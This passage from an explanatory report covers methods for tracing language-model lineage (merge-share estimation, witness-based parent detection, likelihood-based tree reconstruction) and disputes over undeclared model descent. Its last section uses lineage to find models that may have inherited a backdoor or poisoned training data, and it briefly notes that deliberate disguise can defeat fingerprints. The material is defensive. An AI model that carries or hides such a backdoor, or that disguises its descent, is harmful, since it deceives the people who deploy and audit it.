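A merge keeps traces of all its parents. Suppose an investigator suspects that M is a mixture of F and G but doesn't know the proportions. If F's share is α, then every weight in M should be αF + (1 − α)G. Subtracting G gives

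M − G = α(F − G)

An investigator who had M itself could find α from a single weight. In Q, rounding has changed each weight slightly, so different weights give different values of α. The table shows this for three weights from an equal merge, rounded to steps of 0.04.

| F | G | M | Q | F − G | Q − G | α from this weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 0.90 | 1.05 | 1.04 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
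| 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.52 | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.50 |
| −0.30 | −0.20 | −0.25 | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.04 | 0.40 |

Least squares chooses the α that makes the total squared error as small as possible:

α = Σ (F − G)(Q − G) / Σ (F − G)²

In this example, the estimated share is (0.042 + 0.020 + 0.004) / (0.090 + 0.040 + 0.010) = 0.066 / 0.140, or about 0.47. The true share was 0.50. A real fingerprint has about half a million sampled weights for each type of matrix, so most of the rounding errors should cancel out.

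Subtracting one parent also solves a numerical problem. F and G are both fine-tunes of B, so their raw weights are almost identical, and tiny errors could completely change the estimated shares. The differences between them come from fine-tuning and are much easier to tell apart. With more than two parents, the calculation is the same but has more unknowns. Including the base as a candidate covers merges that use only part of each fine-tune's changes.

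Bin Adil and Aamir checked this method against merges with published recipes. Monarch-7B's publisher had combined three models with weights of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and the method recovered 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. In another merge, NeuralPipe-7B, the proportions varied by layer, and the recovered values correlated closely with the published ones (0.999 for the attention matrices and 0.970 for the rest).

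Even so, the tool did not confirm that Monarch-7B is a merge. It confirms a merge only if a mixture removes at least 30% of the error left by the best single parent, and this mixture removed only 21.9%. An ordinary fine-tune can reach about 25% by chance, because adding a second candidate parent nearly always improves the fit a little. The tool can therefore estimate a merge's proportions well even when it can't show that the model is a merge.

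The result also depends on which candidate parents the investigator supplies. AlphaMonarch-7B is a fine-tune of Monarch-7B. When the list included Monarch-7B, the tool correctly gave it a share of 1.000. When the list had only earlier ancestors, the tool gave one of them a share of 0.44, which reflects distant ancestry rather than how the model was made.

### Which model is the parent?

Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so a high score between two models doesn't show which came first. *Witness Overlap* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) solves this by adding a third model from the same family, called a witness.

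Suppose a parent P has weights of 1.00 and 1.00, its child C has 1.20 and 1.00, and another child, the witness W, has 1.00 and 1.20. Going from P to C changes only the first weight, and going from P to W changes only the second, so these two changes have a cosine similarity of 0. Going from C to P lowers the first weight by 0.20, and going from C to W does the same but also raises the second by 0.20. These two changes have a cosine similarity of 0.71 because both undo C's fine-tuning. Of P and C, the starting point that gives the lower similarity is therefore probably the parent.

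The rule works when

ρ / λ < 1/2

where ρ is the cosine similarity between the two children's changes, and λ is the size of C's change divided by the size of W's. Among the real models that Li and colleagues tested, the typical value of ρ / λ was about 0.0008. They used 176 language models in 16 families and took the correct answers from Hugging Face's metadata, which may contain some errors.

| Test | Correct with one witness | Correct with all witnesses |
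|---|---|---|
| Parent and fine-tuned child | 95.3% | 99.4% |
| Base and a merge of two of its fine-tunes | 95.7–97.0% | 97.5–100% |
| All models rounded to 8 bits | 97.0% | 100% |
| Only the child rounded to 8 bits | 99.25% | 100% |

Two earlier methods, which compare a statistic of each model's weights without a witness, got 74% to 77% of the parent–child pairs right. The merge test only places a merge below its base and doesn't identify the models that went into it. The last row looks better than the first because rounding the child helps the method. On the same models without rounding, the method got only 94% right with one witness. The rounding errors appear in both changes measured from the child and make them more alike. This isn't evidence that quantization makes lineage easier to trace in general.

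The 95.3% figure assumes that one model is known to be the other's parent. Telling a parent and child from two siblings is harder, and the method's balanced accuracy on that task was 82.4%. The method is also less reliable when two fine-tunes changed in nearly the same way. For example, three accounts published fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-0.5B whose changes had cosine similarities of at least 0.9999, presumably because they used the same data and settings.

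In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) test a model's parentage using changes in what it knows. They build a third model from the difference between a supposed parent and child, then give all three the same questions. If the child came from that parent, its knowledge plus the knowledge that fine-tuning changed should match the parent's. A small network trained on known pairs scores the match.

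The score falls with each generation separating two models. In one family of image classifiers, it peaked at 0.83–0.88 for parents, 0.54–0.57 for grandparents and 0.39–0.45 for great-grandparents, and was mostly below 0.20 for unrelated models. The score can therefore help reject a false claim that a grandparent is the direct parent. Among real language models, the method identified 97% of the tested relationships in the Llama-3.1-8B family and 99% in the Qwen2.5-1.5B family, with false-alarm rates of 2% and 1% respectively.

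Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, don't need the weights at all. They measure how probable a model finds particular pieces of text. Fine-tuning raises this probability for the training examples, and later descendants tend to keep the increase. For each possible parent and child, the method computes

score = largest rise − the larger of (second-largest rise, largest fall)

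over a set of training tasks. Suppose someone fine-tuned a base on mathematics and then fine-tuned the result on translation. Compared with its true parent, the final model has improved only at translation, so the score is high. Compared with the base, it has improved at both, so the second rise cancels much of the first.

In 25 small family trees of models that the researchers built, the method found the right parent 74% of the time when they had the actual training examples and 56% when they had only similar ones. Guessing would be right at most 17% of the time. The method assumes that the investigator has every model in the tree and knows all the training tasks, and it doesn't cover merges. It also doesn't use the models' weights. When the researchers used them, a simple measure of distance found every link in every tree, but not which model was the parent. The method is therefore most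 useful for models available only through an online service.

### Disputes over undeclared descent

In July 2025 a group called HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* by Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025), measures the spread of the attention weights in each layer and compares the resulting curves between models. Pangu and Qwen had an average correlation of 0.927, while most other pairs were between 0.3 and 0.7.

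Huawei's AI lab replied the next day. According to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), the lab said it had not built the model by further training another manufacturer's model, and that the architecture contained key innovations of its own. Huawei said it had trained the model from scratch on its own Ascend hardware, according to The Decoder. Yicai Global's *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* reports that the lab also said it had followed the relevant standards when using other open-source code. HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub.

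A correlation of 0.927 is a good reason to investigate but weak proof of copying. The method reduces each matrix of millions of weights to a single number. The main comparison covered only twelve models, and some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9. Documented fine-tunes had curves almost identical to their parents', which supports the method, but similar designs and training methods might also produce similar curves. Bin Adil and Aamir write that no neutral party could rerun the numbers during the dispute.

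A Korean case from January 2026 shows how a high similarity score can mislead. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that the head of Sionic AI accused another company, Upstage, of deriving its Solar Open 100B from GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model. He cited a 96.8% similarity between some of the two models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale values between layers. Upstage's chief executive called the similarity a statistical illusion and noted that these weights made up about 0.0004% of the model, according to Asia Business Daily. Digital Today reported that he also disclosed training logs and intermediate versions of the model at a public briefing.

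Sionic AI then revised its analysis in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, explaining that LayerNorm weights are mostly positive in many models, which raises the cosine similarity between any two sets of these weights. For example, the lists 0.5, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6, 0.4, 0.5 score 0.96, although they have little in common beyond their average. Subtracting the average, 0.5, from every number lowers the score to −0.5. A similarity score therefore means little without scores from unrelated models for comparison.

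Bin Adil and Aamir also cite two cases from 2024. They write that the Llama3-V project was largely copied from another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. They also write that volunteers compared weights and found that the claims made for Reflection-70B, a supposedly groundbreaking fine-tune, didn't hold up. Both checks depended on someone with the right skills having time to do them.

### What weight comparisons miss

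Comparing weights can't reveal a distilled model's teacher, because the student doesn't inherit the teacher's weights. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) tested a fingerprint that perfectly separated fine-tuned, pruned and quantized GPT-2 descendants from independent and distilled models. A test of shared weights should exclude distilled models, but an investigator who relied on it to find every model that might have learned a fault would miss them.

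Tests of a model's behaviour can sometimes help identify its parent. Shang and colleagues distilled image classifiers into much smaller networks and detected 76% of the relationships when the smaller network worked fairly well, but only 36% when it worked badly.

Close relatives are also hard to tell apart, even when a tool identifies the family with certainty. For example, modelDNA may find that a fine-tune matches two versions of Mistral-7B equally well and report a tie. Someone who deliberately disguises a model can also defeat fingerprints that researchers had believed were robust.

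### Does knowing the lineage reduce the risk of a backdoor?

Once somebody has found a bad model, a map of model descent can help identify which other models to check. Horwitz and colleagues suggest using such a map to find models that may have inherited a known bias from an ancestor, and the same could be done for a backdoor. Ogawa and colleagues point out that a parent's weakness can pass to its child but not the other way round, so it matters which model is the parent. If F has a backdoor, its descendants M and Q need checking, but its ancestor B does not.

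Hugging Face could search for F's undeclared descendants with fingerprints. At two minutes per model, fingerprinting all 3.27 million models would take one computer about twelve years, or 1,000 computers about four and a half days. Each modelDNA fingerprint is about 1.5 megabytes, so the hub could store them and repeat the search without recomputing them. It should also keep the fingerprints of models it removes, because researchers otherwise can't compare anything with F after its files are gone.

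A simple comparison with F would return far too many models, since every fine-tune of B is similar to every other. Subtracting B first would narrow the search. If X is the model under investigation, the useful score is

cos(X − B, F − B)

An unrelated fine-tune of B should score near 0. An equal merge of F and G should score about 0.71 if the two fine-tunes made unrelated changes of the same size. Some models would score highly because their developers used the same dataset as F. If that dataset was D, those models need checking too.

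Such a search should also use a lower threshold than modelDNA's. A high threshold suits a tool that publicly names a model's parent, because it reduces false accusations. For someone tracing a backdoor, missing a descendant is much worse than running an unnecessary test, so models in the "suggestive" range are worth testing too.

Knowing a model's lineage is much less useful before anyone has found a problem in one of its ancestors. A tester can use it to choose a base model for comparison, and Ogawa and colleagues mention a backdoor detector that works worse without the base's weights. But a close match to a respected base is not evidence of safety, because a fine-tune with a backdoor could be as close to the base as an ordinary one. In modelDNA's test, one ordinary fine-tune of Llama 2 had a cosine similarity of 0.9998 with its parent, and the tool mistook it for a copy.

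Suppose the publishers of M and Q named no parents. If B is in modelDNA's library, a scan of Q would probably identify B as its base. The scan wouldn't identify F, G or M, because the library contains only base models, so the application's owner would still have no reason to suspect F.

If someone then announces that F has a backdoor, the owner can add F and G to the list of candidates and estimate their shares in Q. A share of about 0.5 for F would be strong evidence that Q inherited part of F's weights. An owner who didn't know about G could still test for F by subtracting B, but the estimated share would be less reliable.

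If the announcement concerns D instead, no label in Q's weights will lead back to that dataset. Someone with the original examples could use the approach of Ogawa and colleagues to check whether Q assigns them a higher probability than B does. With the actual training examples, this comparison correctly identified an ancestor's training task in 22 of 24 cases, but Ogawa and colleagues did not test it on merged or quantized models.

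These comparisons would not show whether the backdoor still works in Q, since the merge may have weakened or removed it. But the owner would know to test Q for F's backdoor. If the trigger is public, the test could be as simple as including it in a prompt to Q. If it isn't, the owner has to rely on a scanner or replace Q without knowing whether it was harmful.
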